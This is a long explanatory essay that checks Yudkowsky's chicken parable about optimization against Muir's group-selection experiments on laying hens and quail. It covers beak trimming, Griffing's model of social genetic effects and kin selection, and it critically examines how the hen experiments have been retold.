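# Muir's chickens: how breeding from the best hens can produce worse flocks

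## The parable and the breeding practice behind it

Muir's chickens are laying hens that William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University in Indiana, began breeding in 1982. He kept or rejected whole cages of sisters and half-sisters instead of selecting the best individual hens, and within a few generations far more of his birds survived in crowded cages. Biologists cite the hens in arguments about how evolution works in groups, and management speakers cite them as a warning against hiring only stars. They also serve as a parable about optimization, which means pushing a system hard toward a chosen measure.

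Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, told the parable in a blog post, *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, on 19 November 2007. In his version, breeders who want more eggs breed each generation from the hens that lay the most, expecting output to keep rising. But the hen with the best record may simply be the most dominant bird in the cage, laying well because she has pecked her cage-mates into submission, rather than the one whose body makes eggs most efficiently. The farmer's income depends on the output of the whole cage. Yudkowsky adds that breeding programmes that succeeded in raising egg production also left farmers with hens that would peck each other to death unless they lived alone or had their beaks clipped.

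He says the solution is to breed from the best groups. After six generations, he reports, average survival rose from 160 to 348 days, and egg mass (the total weight of eggs per bird) rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kg. By 58 weeks of age, according to him, 20% of hens had died in the group-selected line, compared with 54% in a control group and 89% in a commercial line with unclipped beaks. These differences are very large for so little breeding, and the next section examines them.

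### Where the figures came from

Yudkowsky credits GreyThumb.blog, where Adam Ierymenko had compared the hens with the collapsed energy company Enron. Ierymenko cited a conference abstract that Muir and Liggett published in 1995. That date presumably explains why Yudkowsky describes the old way of breeding as the practice "before 1995".

Yudkowsky's survival and egg figures match the abstract as given in a 1998 summary, but not quite the full paper. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that survival rose from 169 to 348 days and egg mass from 5.1 to 13.4 kg. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since both measures more than double in either set of figures. It suggests, though, that Yudkowsky worked from the blog and the abstract rather than the paper in which Muir described his method.

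A more dramatic version was already circulating in January 2007, when another blog post, *Nobody here but us chickens…* (2007), reported on a talk by the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. Wilson described two experiments, one that bred from the best layer in each cage and one that bred from the best cages. The first, he said, produced hens that maimed and killed each other: "in six generations you get sociopaths." The papers on the hens don't describe an experiment that bred from the best layer in each cage. Muir compared his group-selected line with an unselected control (birds from the same base stock, bred without selection) and, in the seventh generation, compared both with a commercial line.

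Yudkowsky does not repeat Wilson's mistake. He uses the poultry industry as his example of breeding from the best individuals, so his version depends on how the industry actually chose its hens.

### How breeders choose parents

Artificial selection works when animals differ in a trait and pass part of that difference to their offspring. The breeder measures the trait, breeds from the animals that score highest, and repeats this with their offspring. The inherited share of the variation is called the trait's heritability. If the chosen parents are 20 eggs above the flock's average and the heritability is 0.25, their daughters should average about 5 eggs above it. This 5-egg gain is the response to selection, the change that selection causes from one generation to the next.

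Small gains in egg production add up. The National Agricultural Library's *Poultry Breeds* quotes Heng-Wei Cheng, a biologist at the US Department of Agriculture who worked with Muir, as saying that hens now lay more than 300 eggs a year, compared with four to six for the wild jungle fowl from which people domesticated them.

Cockerels lay no eggs, but they give each daughter half her genes. To judge a cockerel, the breeder mates him to several hens, raises the daughters and averages their laying records. These daughters, who are full or half sisters, make up a sire family. A cockerel can father far more chicks than any one hen can produce, so his average covers many birds, which makes it reliable.

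The same reasoning applies to the hens. A single hen's record depends partly on luck, such as a bout of illness or a draughty corner, but much of that luck cancels out in her family's average. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, recount how the geneticist Jay Lush worked out the best way to weight a hen's own record against her family's average. The breeder should rely mostly on the family's average when heritability is low and on the hen's own record when it is high. A later statistical method, best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), replaced Lush's formula.

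Yudkowsky's account of breeding before 1995 is too simple. Breeders had been weighing family records for decades, not just picking the top performers. But both Lush's formula and standard BLUP still assumed that no hen's record depended on her neighbours. Family records improved a breeder's estimate of how well a hen would lay, but the calculation ignored how she treated the birds around her.

### Shared cages and trimmed beaks

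Over the twentieth century, egg production moved from backyards into large sheds, and hens were moved into wire cages. Muir and colleagues describe the usual American cage as holding five to nine hens, with 412 to 438 square centimetres each, about two thirds of a sheet of A4 paper. In 1994, The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* reported that 95% of North American hens lived in cages, with nine to twelve birds to a cage and an industry minimum of 48 square inches per bird, or about half a sheet.

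Farmers had good reasons to keep hens in cages. Caged hens lay cleaner eggs and carry fewer parasites, a small group settles into a stable order of rank, workers can look after the birds easily, and the eggs are cheap. But caged hens have no room to dust-bathe, roost or nest, their bones grow weak, and they cannot escape a cage-mate that attacks them. The European Union banned the plain battery cage as of 2012, but it remains common in the United States. *Farmed Animal Welfare*, a page from the animal-protection charity MSPCA, puts the share of US hens in battery cages at just under 70% in 2023.

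The attacks take the form of feather pecking, in which one hen pecks at another's plumage and pulls feathers out. Severe pecking leaves bare skin and wounds, and can end in cannibalism, in which hens peck and eat the flesh of a living cage-mate. Yudkowsky treats this as a struggle for rank. Ian Duncan, an animal-welfare researcher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, took a different view in the Monitor's report. He thought henpecking was less a matter of aggression than "a feeding mechanism gone wrong", in which caged hens mistake one another for food. If Duncan is right, the hen that does the damage need not be the dominant one, and it isn't obvious that pecking helps her lay more eggs. The parable's assumption that the hen who pecks the others has the best record would then need separate evidence.

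To limit pecking injuries, the industry trims hens' beaks, removing between a third and a half of the beak by Cheng's account. Producers also keep the lights low so that the birds cannot see injuries on each other, as Muir explains in *Building a kindler, gentler chicken*. Trimming causes pain, and Cheng lists the signs that researchers have found: lasting lethargy, guarding of the beak, eating less, and neuromas, which are tangles of regrown nerve at the stump. Muir and colleagues conclude that the practice exposes billions of chickens a year to acute pain, chronic pain or both. Producers continue it because it works. As of 2022 it was still the most common protection against pecking injuries, according to Informa Markets' *Outbreaks of severe feather pecking*, although several countries had banned it or were considering a ban.

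### Tested alone, housed together

Shared cages gave breeders a second problem. To select a hen, they had to know which eggs were hers, and nobody can tell in a cage of nine. Hens on an open floor can use trap nests, boxes that shut behind a hen until a worker has recorded her identity. Lohmann Breeders' *The Beginning*, a first-hand account from a breeding company, explains that floor tests cost more than single cages and gave less accurate results. The company therefore expanded its single-cage testing and added some tests in group cages.

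Muir described the same industry-wide move to single cages in a 2016 ProSocial World interview, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak*. He objected that breeders were selecting hens in one environment for life in another. Geneticists call it a genotype-by-environment interaction when animals rank differently in different surroundings, so a hen that performs best alone may do poorly in a group.

Muir and colleagues state that the commercial strain behind Yudkowsky's 89% figure was selected on laying in single-bird cages. A hen alone in a cage cannot raise her record by pecking other hens, so those records could not have rewarded bullies in the way Yudkowsky describes. They held no information about bullying, so a breeder could unknowingly select a hen that would kill her cagemates. That is a serious fault in a breeding programme, but it is different from the one in the parable.

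Not every company worked this way. Muir told ProSocial World about one that housed half-sisters together and selected by family, copying maize breeders, who plant the seed from each ear in its own row and judge the row. Muir thinks the company was practising group selection without realizing it, and he credits the method for much of its success in becoming the largest American producer, though other factors may also explain its growth.

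### Two cages

An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a breeder has two cages of four hens each and can tell which hen laid each egg. In one year, the hens in the first cage lay 290, 150, 140 and 120 eggs, and those in the second lay 230, 225, 220 and 215.

Individual selection means breeding from the animals with the best individual records, regardless of how they affect others. Under this rule, the breeder first keeps the hen that laid 290 eggs. Group selection means keeping or rejecting whole groups as parents based on the group's performance. The first cage laid 700 eggs and the second laid 890, so the breeder keeps all four hens from the second cage, and the 290-egg hen in the first cage leaves no daughters.

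Which rule is better depends on why the star hen laid so many eggs, and one year's egg counts cannot show that. If she is a superb layer who happened to live with three poor ones, group selection discards the best bird in the house. If she laid 290 eggs because she kept the others away from the feed, individual selection breeds from the hen that lost the farmer the most eggs.

Group selection had a poor reputation when Muir proposed it. Evolutionary biologists had argued for decades over whether it could shape animals in the wild, where a selfish individual can do well inside a cooperative group and individuals move between groups. Muir recalls that several colleagues laughed openly because everyone "knew" the idea was dead. He replied that a breeder can remove these obstacles by controlling the size of the groups, which animals live in them and which animals mate. Yudkowsky likewise thinks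 the right conditions rarely occur in nature but are easy to impose in a laboratory.

### What Muir and Craig wanted

Before he worked with hens, Muir studied the red flour beetle for his doctorate at Purdue, which Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* dates to 1977. The beetle is a pest of stored grain and breeds in about a month. Muir selected for beetles that could survive in a group on very little food. Those that did grew fast, matured first and ate the slower ones while those were still pupae. Group size mattered a great deal, even though he held the amount of food per beetle constant. The beetle experiment looks much more like the first half of the parable than anything Muir did with the hens.

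After a few years at the University of Kentucky, Muir returned to Purdue as a poultry geneticist. He told ProSocial World that he got the idea for the hen experiment from the beetles. Animal breeders had not been much impressed by his findings in "bugs". Earl Bell, his former doctoral supervisor, warned him that he was risking his tenure with the hen experiment.

His collaborator James Craig, of Kansas State University, studied the genetics of chicken behaviour. According to Anderson (2007), Craig argued in 1992 that different strains of hen behave differently in identical housing, so the difference must be genetic, and genes may therefore influence the behaviour that harms production in shared cages. He reasoned that if breeders selected young hens on how they performed and how much they fought in shared cages, each generation should suit those cages better than the last.

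Both men wanted a hen that could live in a shared cage with its beak intact. Muir's 1996 paper gives the aim as better "adaptability and well-being" in large multiple-bird cages. He disliked beak trimming because it cost money and because, he said in 2016, "it hurt and continued to hurt." He also told the Monitor that his hens could save a producer with 10 million birds up to $4 million a year.

Mary Beth Sweetland of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals told the Monitor that it was absurd to spend years breeding a less aggressive hen when the industry should have been developing humane housing. Muir answered that battery cages may look inhospitable to people but that, for the bird, "there's no place they'd rather be." The 2014 review he wrote with Cheng and Croney contradicts this, citing considerable evidence that such cages raise hens' stress and lower their quality of life. By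 2016 he had a better answer, which was that hens moved to open floors with ten or a hundred times the space killed each other in greater numbers, because they had more territory to fight over and no place to hide. The review also lists high mortality from pecking among the main drawbacks of cage-free systems, so less aggressive hens would be worth breeding even if battery cages were no longer used.

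## What the hen experiment did and did not test

Muir and Craig worked with White Leghorns, a light breed that lays white eggs. They housed each sire family in its own cage and kept or rejected the whole family.

The cages held nine birds at first and twelve later. After the first generation, the hens had whole beaks and bright light, whereas farms ordinarily trim beaks and keep the light dim. Muir and colleagues explain in their 2014 review that the experiment's conditions allowed the hens to peck each other to the full extent. A breeder can't select against behaviour that trimmed beaks and dim light already prevent. Muir told ProSocial World that the company whose birds he had used was still outraged when he presented the work at a conference on poultry welfare.

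Muir first ranked families on egg mass, which also rewards survival because a hen that dies early lays fewer eggs. He later used an index that combined laying rate with survival. Retellings tend to omit that he was breeding for survival too. Craig and Muir's 1996 paper on the hens' behaviour describes a line selected for "increased survival and egg production", but *Nobody here but us chickens…* assures a reader that egg number per group was the only selected trait and that every other change surprised the investigators.

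For comparison, Muir kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds as the selected line. Throughout these generations, the control hens lived one to a cage.

### Generations two to six

Muir reported these changes in the selected line in 1996:

| Selected line, in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
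| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Eggs per hen housed means all the eggs from a cage divided by the number of hens that started there, including those that died. It rose by 160%, which popular accounts quote as the gain in productivity, mostly because hens lived longer. Multiplying days survived by laying rate gives 88 eggs for generation 2 and 237 for generation 6, very close to the reported totals. If only survival had improved and the laying rate had stayed at 0.52, the total would have reached about 181 eggs per hen, compared with about 115 if only the laying rate had improved.

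In their 1998 review, Muir and Craig give a lower starting mortality of 30.6%, which would make the improvement about three and a half fold instead of nearly eightfold. The lower figure may belong to the first generation, before the harsher conditions began, but this is a guess. They also report that egg weight fell, whereas Muir reported no change in his 1996 paper. The review's account is supported by Kuo, Craig and Muir (1991), who found in *Selection and beak-trimming effects on behavior, cannibalism, and short-term production traits* that group-selected pullets (young hens) laid lighter eggs than unselected ones. The cage size and the selection criterion both changed during the experiment, so it is also hard to treat the results across generations as one continuous trend.

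The speed of the improvement surprised Muir most. Most of the gain in survival had come by the third generation, while the laying rate went on rising by about 4% a generation. In the first few generations, the response to selection was larger than the chosen parents' advantage over their own generation, as if parents 20 eggs above average had daughters more than 20 eggs above it. Breeders call the response divided by the parents' advantage the realized heritability, and here it was above 1. That looks impossible if heritability is a share of the variation, and an audience at a European university told Muir so. Other colleagues suspected a single gene with a large effect.

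Muir's explanation is that the hens' genetic effects on one another added to the response, which the theory of such effects allows. Better handling or a healthier year may also have reduced deaths. Muir could not check this because the unselected hens lived alone in those years, so he had no unselected group cages for comparison. In generation 6, mortality was 8.8% in the selected line, which lived in groups, and 9.1% among the control hens, which had no cagemates to peck them. It is impressive that the grouped hens died no more often than hens living alone, but this does not show how many unselected hens would have died in a group that same year.

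### The seventh generation

Muir and Craig filled this gap in the seventh generation. They housed hens from the selected line, the unselected control and the commercial line in both single cages and twelve-bird cages. All the hens had intact beaks. Each stock had 48 of the twelve-bird cages, with room for 576 hens, and each cage held only one stock.

The hens entered the cages at 17 weeks of age. At 58 weeks, mortality in the twelve-bird cages was 20% in the selected line, 54% in the unselected control and 89% in the commercial line. Yudkowsky quotes these figures. The gap between the selected line and the control is the best evidence in the programme. Those two lines came from the same stock and lived in the same kind of cage at the same age, so the gap is mainly due to Muir's selection.

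In single cages no bird died of cannibalism, and the order of the lines changed. The commercial hens laid the most eggs and the heaviest ones, followed by the selected line and then the control. Muir's hens therefore laid better than their unselected relatives even when housed alone, so group selection had improved their laying as well as their behaviour towards other hens. The commercial hens came from ordinary breeding, so their lead in single cages refutes the claim in *Nobody here but us chickens…* that group selection had achieved higher egg production in a few generations than ordinary breeding had in a couple of thousand years.

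Muir and Craig replaced the birds that died, which makes the mortality percentages harder to interpret. If a cage of twelve loses six hens, receives six new ones and then loses three of those, it has had nine deaths, or 75% of its places, although half of the original hens are still alive. If the researchers counted deaths against places in this way, the 89% mortality figure for commercial hens does not necessarily mean that only one in nine survived.

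Replacing dead hens also kept the cages full. On a farm, each death leaves the survivors more room and an attacker fewer victims. In the experiment, an unfamiliar hen took the dead one's place. Newcomers can upset a settled pecking order, so replacement may have caused further deaths in the lines that already had many. The ranking of the three lines seems reliable, since all of them got the same treatment, but the differences between them may be exaggerated. Replacement may also help explain why the selected line had 20% mortality in 41 weeks when its parents' generation had 8.8% in a year.

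Craig and Muir also observed the birds' behaviour. In the twelve-bird cages, the selected hens had the fewest aggressive encounters, the control hens had more, and the commercial hens had the most, which is consistent with the differences in mortality. The stocks also differed in six of twelve categories of everyday adult behaviour, but in all six the selected and control hens were alike and only the commercial hens differed. Group selection can't explain those differences, because it had not separated the selected line from its control. They must come from the commercial line's different history, which may also explain some of its extra mortality.

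Muir's selected birds could still fight. When the researchers staged contests between pairs, selected and control hens were equally aggressive, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. Selection had changed how hens treated the cage-mates they lived with every day. The selected hens were also hardier in the heat, with fewer deaths in group cages than either of the other lines.

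### The line that nobody bred

A proper test of the parable would require a line of hens from the same White Leghorn stock, kept in the same group cages but bred by individual selection. Muir and Craig never bred such a line, and over the years people have come to treat the commercial line as a substitute for it.

Part of this happened through relabelling. Piter Bijma, a geneticist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, reproduces Muir's graph of deaths by age in a set of lecture slides, *Social Interactions in Livestock*. The original key lists the control, the commercial line and "KGB", short for "kinder, gentler bird", Muir's name for the selected line. Bijma added his own key, which labels the commercial line "Individual selected". A companion lecture, *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, gives the procedure as "Select the individual with highest egg number" and cites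 Muir's 1996 paper, which describes no such treatment.

Muir himself has encouraged the confusion. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that Muir and Craig "directly compared" individual and group selection in hens, starting from the same base population. It also states that individual selection "not only failed" but made survival worse.

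The 2014 review contains a possible defence of this. Muir, Cheng and Croney say that both stocks came from one commercial strain, the Dekalb Delta. By their account, the control descends from an early sample of the strain, and the commercial line was sampled 20 years later, after the company had continued selecting. The difference between 54% and 89% would then measure the effect of those years of commercial breeding on the hens, which is how they interpret it.

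The older papers describe a different ancestry. In 1996 Muir called his base stock a synthetic line, which usually means one made by crossing several strains. Kuo and colleagues traced what seem to be the same lines to a population called the North Central Randombred. Both descriptions could be right, because a breeder can cross several strains and then let the offspring breed at random, but neither sounds like a sample of a single commercial strain. A gap of 20 years is also hard to reconcile with the dates. The experiment began in 1982 and its results appeared in 1996, so the first sample would have to be older than the experiment. The papers written closest to the work are probably more reliable.

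Even if the 2014 account is right, the comparison isn't the one in the parable, because the company tested each hen alone, without other hens to compete against.

Wilson's version of the story does include such a contest. He repeats the story when he introduces his interview with Muir, and adds a photograph of three ragged survivors whose six cage-mates had been "murdered". That experiment would have needed a separate egg record for each caged hen, but Muir says later in the interview that breeders could not get such records. Muir doesn't correct Wilson, and neither mentions the contradiction.

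*Beyond 'survival' of the fittest* (2026), a news release from Binghamton University, where Wilson is an emeritus professor, still credits Muir with both of the parallel experiments. The release publicized *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), a survey of 280 studies in which selection acted on more than one level, such as individuals and groups. The wording in the survey is more careful, describing breeding experiments of this kind as "typically" comparing an individual-based treatment with a group-based one. That may well be typical, but Muir's hen experiment is an exception.

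### Do the best layers bully?

The parable also includes the causal claim that hens get the best records by hurting their neighbours. The 89% figure can't support that claim, because hens tested alone had no neighbours to hurt.

The Purdue comparison can't distinguish between two plausible explanations for how breeding from hens kept in single cages could produce a violent flock. The first is that nobody selects against pecking. That alone gives no reason to expect the commercial line to be worse than the unselected control, since nobody selected the control hens for peacefulness either, but the commercial line might have had more violent ancestors. The second is that some of the genes that make a hen lay well alone may also make her dangerous to other hens, for example by giving her a larger appetite or making her mature earlier. Selecting for eggs would then increase pecking even though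 pecking never helped a hen lay more eggs.

Older work on dominance is more directly relevant. In *Social behaviour studies on domestic animals. I. Hens in laying cages*, James and Foenander (1961) determined the social rank of neighbouring caged hens by testing them in pairs. Rank affected early egg production because it changed the age at which hens began to lay. After that, rank did not appear to affect how intensively they laid, and the social effect seemed to occur only when the birds were first housed. This gives the parable limited support, since a breeder who judged hens on their first few months would tend to favour dominant birds, but their earlier start would matter less over a longer record.

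A later experiment tested how selection for egg production affects dominance. Breeders had selected one population of White Leghorns for high egg number and slightly larger eggs. The comparison line had split off from it in 1958 and then gone through ten generations of random breeding. In each of 20 pens, researchers put four hungry hens from each line with a feed trough too small for all eight, and scored which birds kept a place at it. The hens selected for egg production dominated in every pen, although the two lines were similar in body size.

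This is better evidence than the 89%, because the two lines shared an ancestor and only one had been selected for eggs. It suggests that selecting for eggs can produce pushier hens. The selected hens also matured 12 days earlier, and within the unselected line the higher-ranking birds again matured early, which agrees with James and Foenander. But the researchers scored places at a trough, and a hen can hold her place without injuring others. Hens that lay more eggs may also just be hungrier. Neither experiment shows that dominant hens lower the output of a whole cage, as they must in the parable for breeding from them to make the flock worse.

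### Trimmed beaks and milder cages

Muir's results came from conditions harsh enough to kill most of the hens he started with, at least by the 1996 figures. Under milder conditions, there are smaller differences between groups to select on. An attempt to select family groups in a mild environment failed in 1982, probably because when few hens are being hurt, families differ too little in survival for a breeder to tell good ones from bad.

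Kuo and colleagues tested the effect of milder treatment more directly. They left some pullets' beaks whole, removed a quarter of the beak from others and half from the rest, and followed the birds to 40 weeks of age. In each treatment, cannibalism killed fewer group-selected pullets than unselected ones. But the more beak the researchers removed, the fewer birds died from pecking, which left fewer deaths for selection to prevent. A farmer who already trims beaks would gain much less from Muir's hens than the gap between 20% and 54% suggests. The pullets that lost half their beaks also laid more eggs than the others.

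Muir argued in 1996 that his selected line might no longer need beak trimming. He reasoned that its hens died no more often in groups than control hens did alone, so trimming could hardly reduce deaths further. That was a fair inference from generation 6, but it looks somewhat optimistic given the 20% mortality in the next generation, when hens with untrimmed beaks were housed twelve to a cage.

There is less doubt that group selection can work under harsh conditions, because it has worked more than once. The main experiment had only one selected line and one control, so some of the difference between them could be due to the random changes that any small population undergoes over generations. Craig and Muir (1993), in *Selection for Reduction of Beak-Inflicted Injuries Among Caged Hens*, used three selected strains and three unselected ones. They started with stock known for beak injuries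 and judged sire families of 30 or 36 pullets, housed six to a cage, on how many days the birds went without such an injury. Their estimates of heritability in the starting stock ran from 0.05 to 0.17, too low to distinguish from zero, but two generations of selection still reduced the injuries.

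## Why breeding from the best individuals can lower the average

Suppose a gene makes a hen take more than her share of the feed. As a result, she lays 30 more eggs a year and each of her 11 cage-mates lays 5 fewer. If the hens are otherwise equal, she has the best record in the cage, 35 eggs ahead of each of the others. But her cage-mates together lay 55 fewer eggs, so the cage as a whole lays 25 fewer than it would without the gene.

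A breeder who picks the best layers will pick this hen, and her daughters will take the gene into other cages. If it spreads until every hen has it, each hen gains 30 eggs from her own copy and loses 55 because of her cage-mates' copies. The average hen then lays 25 fewer eggs than before the breeding began.

### Griffing's model

The geneticist Bruce Griffing turned this reasoning into a general theory in 1967. Ordinary breeding theory splits an animal's performance into an inherited part and everything else, which counts as environment. Griffing pointed out that an animal's group-mates are part of its environment, and that their behaviour is partly inherited.

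In his model, each animal has a direct effect, which is the effect of its genes on its own performance, and a social effect, which is the effect of its genes on the performance of each group-mate. Many papers call the second an associative or indirect genetic effect. In a group of n animals:

performance = own direct effect + social effects of the n − 1 group-mates + environment

An animal's own social effect is missing from its own record and turns up only in the records of the others. Its full genetic contribution to the group's output is its total breeding value:

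total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

For the greedy hen this is 30 + 11 × (−5), or −25 eggs.

The response to selection is the change in the average total breeding value. Since the breeder chooses parents by performance, it depends on how closely performance and total breeding value go together. Bijma derives the answer in his slides. If group-mates are unrelated, their social effects have no connection with the animal's own genes and drop out of the calculation. What remains is the covariance between the animal's direct effect and its total breeding value, which gives:

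response = (i / σP) × [σ²D + (n − 1)σDS]

Here i is the selection intensity, which is how many standard deviations above the average the chosen parents are, and σP is the standard deviation of performance. The direct variance, σ²D, measures how much animals differ in their direct effects. The direct-social covariance, σDS, is negative when animals that do well themselves tend to harm their group-mates.

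A variance is never negative, so only the second term in the brackets can lower the average. The average falls when σDS is negative and (n − 1) times its size exceeds σ²D. Because the covariance is multiplied by the number of group-mates, even a weak tendency to do well at others' expense can lower the average in a large group.

The ordinary breeder's equation multiplies the parents' advantage by the heritability, which can't be negative, so it can predict slow progress from breeding from the best hens but never a decline. A breeder who relied on it and saw a flock get worse would have to attribute the decline to disease or feed.

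If the breeder selects whole groups on their total output, the bracket becomes σ²D + 2(n − 1)σDS + (n − 1)²σ²S, where σ²S is the variance of social effects. This is the variance of total breeding values, so it cannot be negative. Chance can still lower the average in a particular generation, but group selection doesn't lower it systematically.

### The numbers for quail

Muir and colleagues published the estimates needed to apply the formula in their 2013 study of Japanese quail kept 16 to a cage and weighed at 43 days. The direct variance was 24.6, the direct-social covariance −1.2, the social variance 1.04 and the residual variance, which covers everything not inherited, 124.5.

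The covariance is small beside the direct variance, but it is multiplied by each bird's 15 cage-mates. Since 15 × −1.2 is −18, the bracket falls from 24.6 to 6.6. Competition cancels almost three quarters of the progress the breeder would otherwise make. The variance of performance is 24.6 + 15 × 1.04 + 124.5, or about 165, which makes σP about 12.8 g. At the study's selection intensity of 0.23 per round, the predicted gain is about 0.12 g a round, compared with 0.44 g if the birds had no effect on one another.

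With 22 birds in a cage, the second term would reach −25.2 and the average would start to fall. This assumes that a bird does as much harm to each of 21 cage-mates as to each of 15, which is doubtful if it can only peck one at a time. Bijma's lecture *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits* covers the opposite extreme, in which a fixed amount of harm is divided among the group-mates, so total breeding value doesn't depend on group size.

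The total breeding values of these quail have a variance of 24.6 − 36 + 234, or 222.6, which is more than the variance of performance. This is possible because a quail's total breeding value includes its effects on the records of its 15 cage-mates as well as on its own. In ordinary theory, an animal's breeding value is one component of its own performance, and a component can't vary more than the total if the rest is independent of it. Any one quail's record contains social effects from 15 unrelated cage-mates, which largely cancel out and add only 15.6 to the variance. In a total breeding value, the same bird's social effect counts 15 times in the same direction, which adds 234.

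Individual records therefore don't show much of the inherited variation, which is how the realized heritability of Muir's hens could exceed 1. Group selection can use this hidden variation, especially when group-mates are related. Related birds have similar social effects, so harmful effects are concentrated in some cages and mild ones in others, and cage totals differ more than when birds are mixed at random. Griffing found that selecting groups of unrelated animals gives slow progress, and that progress is even slower with larger groups.

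### Selecting quail for weight

Muir's quail experiments provide the controlled comparison that the work on hens lacks. The quail lines came from the same stock, lived in the same kind of cage, and differed only in how they were bred. A patent application for the methods, *Incorporation of competitive effects in breeding program to increase performance levels*, describes the first comparison, which Muir published in a journal in 2005. He let the birds mate at random for two generations to estimate their direct and social effects, then selected for weight at 43 days.

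He bred one line by standard BLUP, which combines an animal's own record with those of its relatives, and caged unrelated birds together. Its average weight changed by −0.07 g per hatch, with a standard error of 0.26. In the second line he again caged unrelated birds together but selected on total breeding value, and average weight rose by 0.51 g per hatch. In the third he used standard BLUP but caged the birds by family, and average weight rose by 0.80 g per hatch.

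The first line's change of −0.07 g is well within the range of chance, so it is too strong to say, as Bijma's slides do, that the line responded "in the wrong direction". The slides also give mortality at the end of the experiment as 23.8% in this line and 3.4% in the line selected on total breeding value. A later study of rabbits, *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* (2017), reports from Muir's 2005 paper that deaths under ordinary selection rose by 0.32 per hatch, with a standard error of 0.15. There is therefore better evidence that more birds died than that they got lighter.

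The 2013 study isolated the effect of caging. Muir and colleagues used standard BLUP in both lines and fed every cage the same 240 g of mash once a day. In one line each cage held a single sire family, and in the other no two birds in a cage had the same father. The researchers replaced the poorest breeders after each round of selection, with about five rounds to a generation. After 18 rounds, they had these results:

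| | Caged with kin | Caged at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in weight per round | 1.30 g | 0.13 g |
| Gain predicted by the theory | 1.8 g | 0.1 g |
| Mortality, rounds 10 to 18 | 6.6% | 8.5% |

The gain in the random cages had a standard error of 0.40, so it was not clearly different from zero either. The formula predicts a gain of about 0.1 g, and neither experiment was precise enough to distinguish that from zero or a slight fall. The two results may not be fully independent, since Muir and colleagues call the earlier work a companion to this experiment.

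The mortality figures are harder to reconcile. With much the same selection in random cages, mortality was 23.8% in one experiment and 8.5% in the other. Part of the gap may be because the first figure comes from the end of an experiment and the second is an average over nine rounds, but the larger figure is a poor guide to the usual effect of this kind of selection.

The researchers recorded a bird that died before weighing as 0 g, so deaths lowered the average weight. But deaths explain only a small part of the difference between the lines. For birds of about 90 g, a difference of 1.9 percentage points in mortality changes the average by less than 2 g, while the gap between the lines grew by about 21 g over the 18 rounds. Most of the benefit must have come from better growth among the survivors.

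Breeding from the best individuals mostly wasted the breeder's effort in these quail. According to the patent application, direct effects rose in the ordinary line while social effects fell, and the two cancelled out. These trends are estimates from the same statistical model that the experiment was meant to test, so they are weaker evidence than the weights. A separate feeding trial gives them some support, because birds from the ordinary line ate the most when feed was unlimited but had only middling growth. Fighting may have used up the extra energy, but the trial didn't test this guess.

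The application describes a computer simulation in which the average clearly fell. With eight animals to a group and strong competition, ordinary selection lowered performance by about 12.7 units a generation, but with weak competition it had almost no effect. Both results agree with Griffing's formula, as expected, because the simulation used his model of how animals affect one another.

### Why relatives matter

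A quail that steals food from its siblings lowers the weights of birds that share its genes, so the breeder is less likely to select birds carrying those genes. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives the general formula for selecting on an animal's own record. With relatedness r among group-mates, the bracket becomes r times the variance of total breeding values plus (1 − r) times its old value. For half-siblings, r is 0.25, so with the quail estimates the bracket rises from 6.6 to 0.25 × 222.6 + 0.75 × 6.6, or about 61.

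BLUP increases the advantage. It scores a bird partly on its siblings' weights, and in the kin cages those siblings were its cage-mates. Muir and colleagues calculate that this gave each cage-mate's weight 0.23 times as much influence on the score as the bird's own. In random cages the siblings lived with other birds, so their weights gave no information about how the bird treated its cage-mates.

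Ellen and colleagues made similar calculations for survival in untrimmed laying hens, using genetic estimates from purebred lines and from crossbreds, which are the hens that farms actually keep. They predicted these changes in days survived for one generation of selection at an intensity of 1:

| Hens and method | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purebred, individual selection | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
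| Purebred, group selection | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |
| Crossbred, individual selection | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Crossbred, group selection | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

The direct-social covariance was positive in the purebreds, so individual selection should work. It was negative in the crossbreds, so breeding from the longest-lived hens in mixed cages would shorten the average life. The parable could therefore apply to one strain of hen but not another. These are predictions, though, and they concern survival rather than eggs.

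Older work by James Craig comes closer to supporting the parable's claim about bullies. He bred one line of hens for high social dominance and another for low. According to the patent application, the dominant line laid much less than the submissive one in floor pens and shared cages, but at least as much when each hen lived alone. This is evidence that dominant hens can lower the output of a whole group, which the dominance studies described earlier didn't provide. But Craig selected for dominance itself, so the result doesn't show that the best layers in a mixed cage are the dominant ones.

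### Kin selection or group selection?

Because Muir's groups were families, biologists can also interpret his results as kin selection. W. D. Hamilton developed this theory in the 1960s to explain how a gene for helping others can spread if those others are likely to carry it too. The gene spreads when rb > c, where c is the helper's loss in reproductive success, b is the others' total gain and r is their relatedness to the helper.

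Craig and Muir themselves suggested in 1991 that kin selection had favoured tolerant hens, according to the patent application, which also calls their selection against beak injuries "kin-selection". In their 2014 review, Muir and colleagues use the term for selecting individuals that live in family groups, but acknowledge that the literature is inconsistent.

The 2013 quail experiment is the best evidence for the kin-selection interpretation. Nobody kept or rejected a whole cage, yet caging birds with relatives made the gain ten times larger. Bijma also shows that relatedness and the weight a breeder gives to group-mates' performance have the same influence on whether the response is positive or negative, so increasing either can turn a negative response positive.

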